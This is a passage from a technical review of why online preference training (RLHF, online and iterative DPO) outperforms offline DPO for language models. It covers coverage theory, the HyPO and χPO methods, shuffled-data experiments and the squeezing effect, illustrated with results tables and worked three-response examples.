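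All the samples came from one batch drawn before this training began, so "online" here means a single round of relabeling, without continuous sampling. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table shows how often the model's summary won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
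| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then an online round | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With equal numbers of policy updates, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points on the smaller model and 5.9 on the larger. After offline DPO, an online round added 9.6 points to the smaller model, while a second offline pass added 2.5. The reward model was trained on no comparisons beyond those used for DPO, yet it still improved the DPO policy.

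On the larger model, the extra online round added 4.5 points, but the result was 1.4 points worse than training online directly from the starting model. That difference is too small to interpret, because with 600 posts, sampling error alone is about two points for a single run.

A weak offline baseline doesn't explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and obtained higher scores than earlier papers had. Using those settings for online DPO should, if anything, favor the offline method. Model developers often tune the two separately. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes separate searches over the learning rate, the KL penalty and the batch size.

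Swamy and colleagues tested whether online DPO had only learned to produce answers that GPT-4o prefers. They calculated an objective that combines fit to the human comparisons with the KL penalty, and the online round improved that too. Under the equivalence theorem, both methods reach the same best policy, so the improvement suggests that offline DPO had stopped short of it. But the improvement could also arise because this objective differs from DPO's, which never measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

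The matched design removes differences in the loss, the comparisons, the starting model and the number of policy updates. Several differences remain:

- **Choice of pairs.** The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than a typical human-labeled pair, and the reward model labels them consistently, while people disagree.
- **Distance from the starting model.** In the online round after offline DPO, the penalty applies to leaving the DPO policy, so the model can move further from the original reference policy. Tang and colleagues address this in their own experiments by comparing methods at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.
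- **Total training.** The reward model received its own pass over the comparisons, at ten times the learning rate used for DPO.

### More prompts and narrower data

In further experiments, Swamy and colleagues tested one explanation that extra examples make a good policy easier to find even when they contain no new information, as self-play did for AlphaZero. If online samples help in this way, more of them should help more. They added prompts from the dataset of human-written summaries, sampled responses to them and labeled the responses with the reward model. This nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate.

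The result weakens this explanation without ruling it out. The original online run already used one pair for each prompt in the preference dataset, so redundant examples may have stopped helping before more were added. A stronger test would start with very few online pairs and measure how quickly performance improves as their number grows.

Another possibility is that a reward model can learn from varied data in a way that a policy can't. The human comparisons include summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues tested this by building a narrower dataset. They sampled both summaries in each pair from the starting model, had GPT-4o choose the winner, and repeated the offline and online training.

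On this dataset, online DPO from the starting model roughly matched offline DPO, but an online round after offline DPO still improved the policy. Swamy and colleagues conclude that online training doesn't need varied data to have an advantage.

In the main experiment, online DPO from the starting model changed both the responses and the labels, and gained about six points. On the narrow dataset, the offline pairs already came from the starting model, so online DPO mainly changed the labels, and it only tied with offline DPO. This suggests that much of the original gain came from training on the model's own responses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o was now both the labeler and the judge. Offline DPO could learn the judge's preferences directly, which may also have helped it catch up.

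### Separating new labels from new responses

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested more directly how much the labels contribute. They used a reward model based on Mistral 7B as the source of true preferences, both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. They then fitted a second reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same Pythia 2.8B checkpoint as the policy.

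The experiments also included DP3O, a method intermediate between offline and iterative DPO. It keeps the original responses but adjusts their labels using the fitted reward model. DPO treats every preferred response as certain to win. If the reward model assigns that response a 70% chance of winning, DP3O uses a target between 70% and 100%, depending on how much weight the developer gives the original label.

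| Method | Responses | Labels | Average win rate | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original | Original | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Original | Original, adjusted by the reward model | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Policy's own | Reward model | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

The win rate averages comparisons with the starting model and with the preferred responses in the dataset. Adjusting the labels closed half of the gap in win rate between offline and iterative DPO, and about a third of the gap in true reward. DP3O and iterative DPO still differ by almost five points, so the fresh responses could matter substantially, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as comparable. The effects of adjusted labels and fresh responses may not simply add up, because iterative DPO uses only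 the reward model's choice of winner and discards its probabilities.

When a DPO policy supplied the probabilities instead of the reward model, the results got worse. Softer labels alone therefore don't explain the improvement, which probably occurs because the reward model predicts preferences more accurately than the policy does. However, the experiment favors reward models, because the true preferences come from another neural reward model and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

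Differences in label noise could explain why these findings differ from the tie on Swamy and colleagues' narrow dataset, where labels from a reward model brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues drew labels at random according to the true probabilities, so the less preferred response sometimes won. A reward model can average out this noise across similar pairs. GPT-4o probably labels more consistently, leaving less noise for a reward model to remove.

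The benefit also depends on how good the reward model is. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, which makes the labels nearly random, offline DPO did little harm and won 52% of comparisons with the starting model. Iterative DPO won only 17%, and its win rate fell with every round as the policy trained on more of the reward model's mistakes.

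## Responses the preference data never covers

A preference dataset contains only a few of the many responses a language model could give to each prompt. Training can push the policy towards responses that nobody compared, where the data gives neither method direct evidence of quality. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between the training data and the policy's responses. According to one explanation, online training works better because it limits the damage from this shift.

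*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this account. It accepts that two-stage RLHF and DPO start from the same comparisons, and attributes the difference between them to how each uses the reference policy, which assigns a probability to any response, including those never compared. RLHF checks fresh samples from the policy being trained against the reference, while DPO checks only the responses in the dataset. RLHF needs no further information about people to do this, so the account is compatible with the data processing inequality.

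### Measuring coverage

If the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, the density ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is how many times as often a policy π gives a response as the reference policy does. If the ratio is 10, an error in that response's reward gets ten times as much weight under π as it did when the reward was fitted.

Song and colleagues compare two conditions:

- **Global coverage** holds if a constant C_glo bounds the density ratio for every response and every policy.
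- **Local coverage** holds if a constant C_k bounds the ratio for every policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most k.

In the three-response example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that always answers C has the largest ratio of policy probability to reference probability, 1/0.2 = 5, so C_glo is 5. The optimal policy has a KL divergence of only 0.32 from the reference, and no policy within that distance gives any response more than about 2.8 times its reference probability, so C_k is about 2.8 for k = 0.32.

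For a language model, C_glo is enormous. If a policy may put all its probability on any one response, C_glo is at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for 100 tokens. Local coverage is a weaker condition, but it can also fail badly. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so rare responses contribute little to it. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred multiplies it by ten million but adds only 0.15 to the KL divergence. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that C_k is reasonably small.

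### A response that nobody compared

Suppose labelers compare A with B often enough that the data match B's true win rate of 73%, but never compare C with anything. With β = 1, DPO requires π(B)/π(A) = 0.6 × e = 1.63. Any probability for C is compatible with that ratio.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers C | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.35 |
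| KL-regularized solution if C's reward is 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.582 | 0.10 |
| Nearly always answers C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.582 | 1.16 |

In RLHF, C's reward is also a guess. If the reward model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5, reinforcement learning gives C a probability of 0.20. For C to reach 0.90, the reward model would have to score it at about 4.1, far above any response in the comparisons.

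This protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.1, a score of 2 would give C almost all the probability, whether or not C is a good response.

### Why online sampling needs less coverage

The theorems give both methods an equally accurate reward. On responses drawn from the reference policy, the average squared error of the learned reward is at most some small number e, whether that reward is explicit or implicit. Song and colleagues then bound how far each trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-penalized objective. The bound is proportional to C_glo√e for DPO and to C_k√e for RLHF. The argument goes as follows:

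1. Each trained policy is optimal for its own learned reward. It can fall short of the best policy only through errors in that reward, on responses that one of the two policies gives.
2. The labels limit those errors only on responses from the reference policy. Going from the reference policy to another policy can multiply the errors by as much as the density ratio.
3. An RLHF policy cannot go far. Staying at the reference policy costs nothing, so the optimal policy never pays more in KL penalty than it gains in reward. If all scores lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R and the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Local coverage within that distance is enough.
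4. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no such limit. The policy can end up anywhere, so only global coverage bounds the ratio.

Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses to show that DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy never gives one of the three. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of the other two by the same small amount d. Their probabilities are then multiplied by e^(−d/β), and the third response gets the remaining 1 − e^(−d/β), which is 63% if d and β are both 0.1. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

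The same construction would also make RLHF fail if the reward model gave the third response an infinite score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded scores, which is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. They see no equally natural limit on a policy's implicit reward. The theoretical advantage of RLHF therefore depends on bounded scores as well as online sampling.

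The bounds are also too loose to predict the size of the gap. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL divergence could reach 40, and a policy with that divergence could have a density ratio of e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

### Whether training reaches the bad solutions

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy two-stage RLHF can return also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot return some of the policies that minimize it. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. In the dataset's only comparison, the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has zero probability, however the first and third share the rest, so DPO could return probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. RLHF multiplies the third response's reference probability of zero by a finite number, so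 it can only return 1, 0 and 0.

The example depends on that zero probability. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, and any policy that does the same is optimal for some reward function. RLHF could therefore reach the same policies as DPO if reward models could output arbitrarily high scores, so the difference the theorem describes depends on scores being bounded.

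Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, find similar minimizers without relying on a zero. They assume that each response appears in only one comparison and has its own parameter. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected responses lose all their probability, wherever that probability goes. Nearly all of the model's probability can end up on responses outside the dataset, leaving almost none for the preferred ones. A larger β slows this shift but doesn't rule it out.

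These results show that bad solutions exist, but they don't show that DPO finds them. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) raises this objection to the counterexample from Song and colleagues.

The three-response example supports the objection. Suppose each response has its own logit and we train with plain gradient descent. Every comparison of A with B raises one of their logits, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, training lowers A's logit by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.5. C ends up with a probability of 0.20, the same as in the KL-regularized solution with a reward of 0.5.

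A real network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on one pair of responses also changes the probabilities of responses outside the preference data. Xu and colleagues observed a harmful case of this in small networks trained on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of some of these from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept their probability low because its KL penalty applied to them directly.

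DPO failed more severely in their programming experiments. They used it to train Code Llama 34B on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. After one pass through the data, the model solved none of the test problems, even with 1,000 samples per problem and ten of them submitted. The starting model had solved 15.2%, and PPO reached 22.4%. Much of the DPO model's output was meaningless code, as one would expect if probability had shifted to text unlike anything in the dataset. As in their other programming experiments, though, PPO and DPO weren't trained on the same data, so PPO's lead doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

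Sharing parameters can also help. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features, with comparisons among only the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, yet both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more likely and made the preferred responses in the dataset less likely. The comparisons covered every feature, so the learned reward extended correctly to new combinations. So a fall in the probability of preferred responses, which many researchers have noticed in DPO runs, is not always a fault. The problem is also smaller than the count of 10^470 responses suggests, since a dataset may cover the relevant features while missing nearly every response.

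Without the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses despite having no evidence that they were good. Plain gradient descent on separate logits wouldn't do this, so some other detail of the simulation presumably caused it.

### HyPO

If DPO's weakness is that it never measures KL divergence on its own samples, adding that measurement should help. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

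DPO loss on the dataset + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons. It then samples responses from the current policy and lowers the probability of those that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. HyPO uses no labels or reward model scores for these samples, so it isolates the effect of online regularization.

The test used Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. It did not include a PPO run. The PPO results cited come from *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a different reinforcement learning method and uses PPO as a baseline in a similar setup.

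| Study and method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Song and colleagues, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | 50.5% | 49.0 |
| *REBEL*, DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| *REBEL*, PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |

HyPO beat DPO by 4.3 points on the smaller model and 6.1 on the larger, and stayed closer to the reference policy on both. PPO beat DPO by 9.0 and 13.7 points, so HyPO gained a little under half as much. The comparison is rough because the DPO baselines for HyPO and PPO differ by nine points on the larger model.

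HyPO also did better than DPO in general chat when Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% for the starting model, 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. In these runs, HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked, so its advantage may not be due entirely to the KL penalty.

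Sampling made HyPO slower to train than DPO. Training took four to five hours instead of one to two on summarization, and 18 hours instead of three on chat.

### A pessimistic offline method

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that an offline method can guard against errors on poorly covered responses without sampling new ones. They use pessimism, the offline reinforcement learning principle that a learner should assume the worst plausible value for a response when the data leave its value uncertain. A KL penalty does this poorly because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so they add the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself.

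If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference policy. The added penalty lowers this limit to something on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11.

The derivation of DPO still works with this combined penalty. Writing ρ for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the new method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces log ρ in the DPO loss with ρ + log ρ:

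−log σ(β[ρ_w + log ρ_w] − β[ρ_l + log ρ_l])

The full method also clips the difference inside σ. The implicit reward now rises much faster as a response becomes more likely, so the policy can fit the same labels with a smaller change in probability.

χPO needs only single-policy coverage. The number of comparisons it needs to match a given good policy grows in proportion to that policy's own average density ratio, however badly the data cover other policies. The number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough even for RLHF with a KL penalty.

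An example from Huang and colleagues shows why. Suppose the reference policy gives four responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken estimate | DPO, β = 0.1 | χPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Common and bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

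The learner is told that one of two rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. About 12% of the time, the ten comparisons in the dataset include neither response, and the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, DPO puts nearly all the probability on the bad response, and the average true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.30 to 0.03. With the same wrong guess, χPO puts less probability on the bad response, and the average rises to 0.36. Two-stage RLHF with the same reward estimate and β would return the same policy as DPO, so online sampling doesn't prevent this failure.

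In experiments on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, χPO helped most where DPO did worst.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses when the penalty is weak, but χPO does not. With the usual settings (a β of 0.05 and one pass over the data), the difference between them is smaller than the experimental error. A well-tuned DPO run may therefore lose little to the problem that χPO fixes, in which case that problem can't explain much of why such a run does worse than online training.

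Pessimism can't make up for missing data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a coverage-dependent limit on every purely offline method, though training with new labels can improve coverage as it proceeds. The guarantee for χPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a comparable guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

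### How much of the gap coverage explains

Swamy and colleagues accept that poor regularization is part of why DPO underperforms, but doubt it is the whole cause. Swamy also co-wrote the coverage paper.

The most direct evidence that coverage doesn't explain the whole gap is that HyPO, which adds the missing penalty, still trails PPO. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty may have been too weak. HyPO's KL divergence was 49 and PPO's was 27, so a larger λ might have closed more of the gap. But on the smaller model, HyPO stayed as close to the reference policy as PPO did and still had a win rate five points lower. In the *REBEL* experiments, DPO and PPO also had nearly identical KL divergences on the smaller model, and PPO led by nine points. Two policies at the same distance can still favor very different responses, but a limit on distance can't explain why PPO's were better. Song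 and colleagues themselves suggest that the learned reward function may generalize better.

SimPO, an offline method that drops the reference policy from its loss, performs well on several benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit regularization matters less than the coverage account implies. The evidence is indirect, because a low learning rate and a short training run can keep a policy near its starting point without any penalty. SimPO's good results also don't show that it matches an online method trained on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues add that online methods outperform offline ones even on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy isn't particularly useful.

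They also point out that the gap remained even though their offline and online runs used the same DPO loss with the same β. But the same loss can restrain the policy differently in the two settings, because it constrains only the responses in its training pairs. In the online runs those pairs came from the starting model, so the constraint applied to responses the policy was likely to give. In the three-response example, adding pairs that include C would fix C's probability without any change to the loss. The remaining gap is therefore compatible with the coverage account.

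The account predicts that same-data online training would lose its advantage if the data covered every response well, with enough labels to determine each reward. Real datasets can't meet that condition. With partial coverage, the advantage should shrink when the offline responses come from the starting model, and grow when training runs longer or β is smaller. The account can explain why offline and online DPO tied on the narrow dataset that Swamy and colleagues sampled from their starting model. It can also explain why a further online round helped, if the policy had by then moved away from those samples.

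If reinforcement learning still beat offline fine-tuning when the preference data had full coverage of possible responses, the gap would need another cause. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with full coverage if the network can't represent the true reward. Tang and colleagues tested the role of coverage more directly by training offline on shuffled data from an online run.

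## Training on the current model's own responses

Online training may also work better because a model learns more from its own current responses than from old ones. This benefit is harder to explain than the effect of gaps in the data. When online and offline training use the same preference data, the data processing inequality means that fresh responses add no evidence about what people prefer, and Swamy and colleagues object that it is unclear how they could help.

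### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the most detailed test. They used four sets of comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. In place of human judges, they used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the original labels. This "golden" judge relabeled every comparison and later scored the trained policies. The policies had 770 million parameters, as did the separate preference model that labeled responses in the online runs. The preference model and the offline policies learned from the same relabeled comparisons.

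The offline runs had some advantages. They learned directly from the judge's labels, while the online runs relied on a smaller model trained to imitate those labels. Tang and colleagues also tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs, but only one configuration for the online runs.

The comparison matched policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that moves further from it has had more opportunity to improve. Win rates were measured on 2,048 prompts against a strong policy trained online with the judge's own labels. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest on summarization and helpfulness. Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting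 model, a pattern known as overoptimization.

### The same data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested whether online data is simply better data by saving every pair from an online run and training a fresh copy of the starting model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again with the same loss.

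On most of the datasets, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training and clearly worse than the online run. Light shuffling didn't reduce performance, but heavier shuffling did.

The shuffled run had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, so a difference in information can't explain the result. The same samples gave a better policy in one order than in another, although Swamy and colleagues doubt that an equal number of online samples could make learning easier for the same optimizer. The equivalence theorems don't predict this effect of order because they assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, where order no longer matters. Swamy and colleagues' experiment with extra prompts doesn't test the effect, because it added samples without making them fresher.

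Tang and colleagues also found direct evidence that training ends far from the optimum. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the implicit reward of an optimal policy would rank the policy's own responses correctly. None of the trained policies, including those trained online, ranked their own responses significantly better than chance.

Shuffling may have changed the optimum as well as the path of optimization. The best policy under the IPO loss depends on which responses the training pairs contain, because IPO rewards a response for how often it beats the others in the data. In the three-response example, with β = 0.1, IPO's solution makes C 4.5 times as likely as B if the pairs come from the reference policy. If they come from the policy with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the ratio is 5.8. The optimum therefore shifts during an online run as the policy changes, while a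 shuffled run trains toward a fixed average of those optima. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how often each response appears when the data cover every response and follow the Bradley–Terry model, so repeating the experiment with DPO would be a cleaner test.

The shuffled pairs also come from a different policy's training run. If the new learner starts to favor a bad response that the online policy never gave, no pair in the data corrects it. An online learner would soon sample that response and receive a label for it. The experiment therefore counts against the explanation that online data covers a wider or better range of responses, but not against the narrower one that a learner needs labels on its own mistakes.

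When Tang and colleagues replaced the original comparisons with shuffled online data, they also replaced the judge's labels with the preference model's. The change in labels brought little gain too. Adjusting the labels helped more in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, probably because their labels were noisy. Tang and colleagues' judge always chose the response it rated higher, so its labels had no such noise for a reward model to average out.

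### Strong responses or familiar ones

Shuffling moves some of the online run's poor early responses to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which both responses came from the fully trained online policy, and had the judge label them. Even after 20,000 updates, the policy trained on this data was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that wrote the responses. In theory, IPO should improve on the policy that supplies its data, but the proof assumes that the data cover every possible response.

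They then varied how far the responses were from the starting model and how much the two in a pair differed.

| Source of the two responses | Responses close to the starting model | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | Both | Among the best |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 updates | One | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Neither | Poor |
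| Online policy after 4,000 updates, both responses | Neither | Poor |

The original responses count as close to the starting model's own because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on them. A large difference in quality within a pair didn't help when both responses were unfamiliar to the model. Pairs helped most when the starting model might have written at least one of the responses, which makes early offline training resemble online training. This finding also fits the success of Swamy and colleagues' online run, which used a single batch of samples from the starting model.

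### Ranking responses and writing them

Offline training teaches a policy to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, but Tang and colleagues found that the policies that did this best did not write the best responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. Online policies ranked about half correctly, or slightly fewer, but wrote better responses. Ranking accuracy also had little correlation with win rate among the offline policies.

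They suggest that an online policy never has to master a fixed set of comparisons. As soon as it improves on one batch, its responses change, so the next batch contains different comparisons. These results concern how well the policy itself ranks responses, so the accuracy of the separate model that labels the responses may still matter.

Training also made the dataset's preferred responses less likely in every kind of run, with the sharpest drop in the offline runs. The loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so a policy can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In online training, the policy has just produced both responses in each pair, so lowering the probability of one directly changes what it is likely to write next.

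### When the order matters less

On Chatbot Arena data, training on shuffled online data worked nearly as well as online training, so for that dataset, training on the right responses may be enough, regardless of their order.

Tang and colleagues also tested a "Best-of-2" loss, which fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response of each pair and ignores the other. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three datasets, with Chatbot Arena again the exception. But offline training on the shuffled online data matched online training over the range of KL divergence that this loss produces. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for losses that lower the probability of rejected responses.

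Training on the current model's own responses may also matter less for larger models. Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, keeping the same 770-million-parameter preference model. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed considerably. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close. Leading models are now far larger and start from much better training, so these experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

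### Good responses that the starting model rarely gives

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh samples from the current model help most on tasks where the starting model rarely gives the best responses.

Tajwar and colleagues' simplest task used one-token prompts and ten-token responses, with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The reward was known exactly, so the policy did not have to learn it from preferences. In each round, the policy sampled several responses and trained on the best. The researchers kept the total number of samples fixed and varied how many they drew at a time, since smaller batches come from a more recent policy. Smaller batches gave better results, especially when the highest reward went to tokens that the starting policy seldom chose.

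They then fine-tuned language models with rewards based on response length, so they could measure true quality exactly. The policy learned from a reward model fitted to comparisons, as in two-stage RLHF.

| Task | Best response | Responses in the preference data | Benefit of fresher samples with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the starting model's | Clear |
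| Mode Length | Close to the average length | Similar to the starting model's | Little or none |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Mostly much shorter than the starting model's | Clear, with the widest gaps in learned reward |

Swamy and colleagues read this work as a claim about rewards that peak outside the preference data, which would require reward models to extrapolate better than policies do. Skew Length doesn't fit that reading, because its preference data contained many short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. The policy had to reach a region that the reward model's training data already covered.

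Resampling makes that easier because each round builds on the last. Suppose response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 30. The shortest of four samples will average about 169 words. If the policy learns to average 169 words with the same spread, the shortest of four new samples will average about 138. If we instead kept drawing groups of four from the original policy, the shortest in each group would still average about 169.

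Training on the current model's own responses helps only if the reward model stays accurate as those responses change. Human preferences are harder to extrapolate than a simple rule about length. Tajwar and colleagues found the same benefit in a more realistic test, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to follow instructions and a reward model from a larger study judged the responses in place of humans. But they did not examine how the benefit depends on the quality of the learned reward.

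It is less clear how stale a sample can be before it does harm. In the Min Length task, PPO learned more slowly with batches of 256 than with batches of 64, even though the last update on each larger batch used responses from a policy only three updates old. Yet eight passes over each batch did not hurt PPO, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's limit on probability ratios. Lanchantin and colleagues waited 100 updates between rounds of sampling without losing accuracy on math. The number of updates is probably a poor measure of staleness, because the size of each update varies widely between setups.

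Tajwar and colleagues found a further benefit from losses that lower the probability of rejected responses. In their experiments, DPO on fresh samples beat both offline DPO and PPO on the tasks where the best responses were rare.

Tajwar and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that training on fresh samples minimizes reverse KL divergence, while offline fine-tuning on selected responses minimizes forward KL. Both lead to the same policy if the network can represent it, but training usually stops before reaching it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a reverse-KL update shifts probability between responses more aggressively than a forward-KL update. The conditions matter because reverse KL scales each response's update by its current probability. In the three-response example, the first update with a step size of 1 raises C's logit by 0.26 under reverse KL and by 0.33 under forward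 KL. The theory therefore doesn't readily explain why fresh samples helped most when good responses were rare, which repeated resampling explains more naturally.

### What happens when training pushes down an unlikely response

Recent work gives a more specific reason why training on old responses can harm a policy. Suppose a model has four candidates for its next word, and training lowers the probability of one. A gradient step lowers that word's logit and raises the logits of the other three, each in proportion to that candidate's current probability. The table shows the effect of one large step.

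| Next word | Before | After pushing down "splendid" | After pushing down "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| fine | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| great | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| splendid | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Lowering the unlikely word's probability makes the most likely word even more likely, while "fine" and "great" become less likely although nobody judged them. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. If training lowers the likely word's probability instead, that probability spreads among the alternatives.

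When DPO lowers the probability of the words in a rejected response, it can, over many updates, concentrate probability on whatever the model already favored, including repetitive text. Raising the probability of the preferred response's words would cancel this side effect if they followed the same text as the rejected ones. But once the two responses diverge, their later words follow different text, so the model receives only the downward push along the rejected response.

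*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why on-policy DPO does better. A response sampled from the current policy is fairly likely under that policy, so using it as the rejected response causes less squeezing. The starting policies tested in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) did assign higher probabilities to their own responses than to responses from other sources for the same prompts.

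If that is the reason, making old rejected responses more familiar before DPO should also help. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes first fine-tuning the model on both responses in each pair. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. But Tang and colleagues had also fine-tuned their starting model on both responses, and their offline runs still did worse than their online ones. So initial unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, although the old responses may become unfamiliar again as training lowers their probability.

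The explanation does fit Tang and colleagues' results with the Best-of-2 loss, which never trains the model to make a response less likely. The order of the data stopped mattering when they used this loss. The explanation also suggests that a better optimizer could recover some of the benefit without new samples. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply. An optimizer that penalizes such curvature reduces squeezing.

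Preferred responses may also become less likely because training examples affect one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single pair. This made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely changed the probabilities of unrelated responses. When they trained on many pairs at once, many preferred responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

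Kim and colleagues also show that, if updates to different responses don't interfere with each other, the size of DPO's update to a response depends on how often that response appears in the data. So on-policy data concentrates learning on the responses the policy currently gives. Kim and colleagues recommend including more high-quality responses, but Tang and colleagues used data from a strong policy without success, which suggests that this works only if the model being trained is also reasonably likely to produce those responses.

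### Making old responses work as well as new ones

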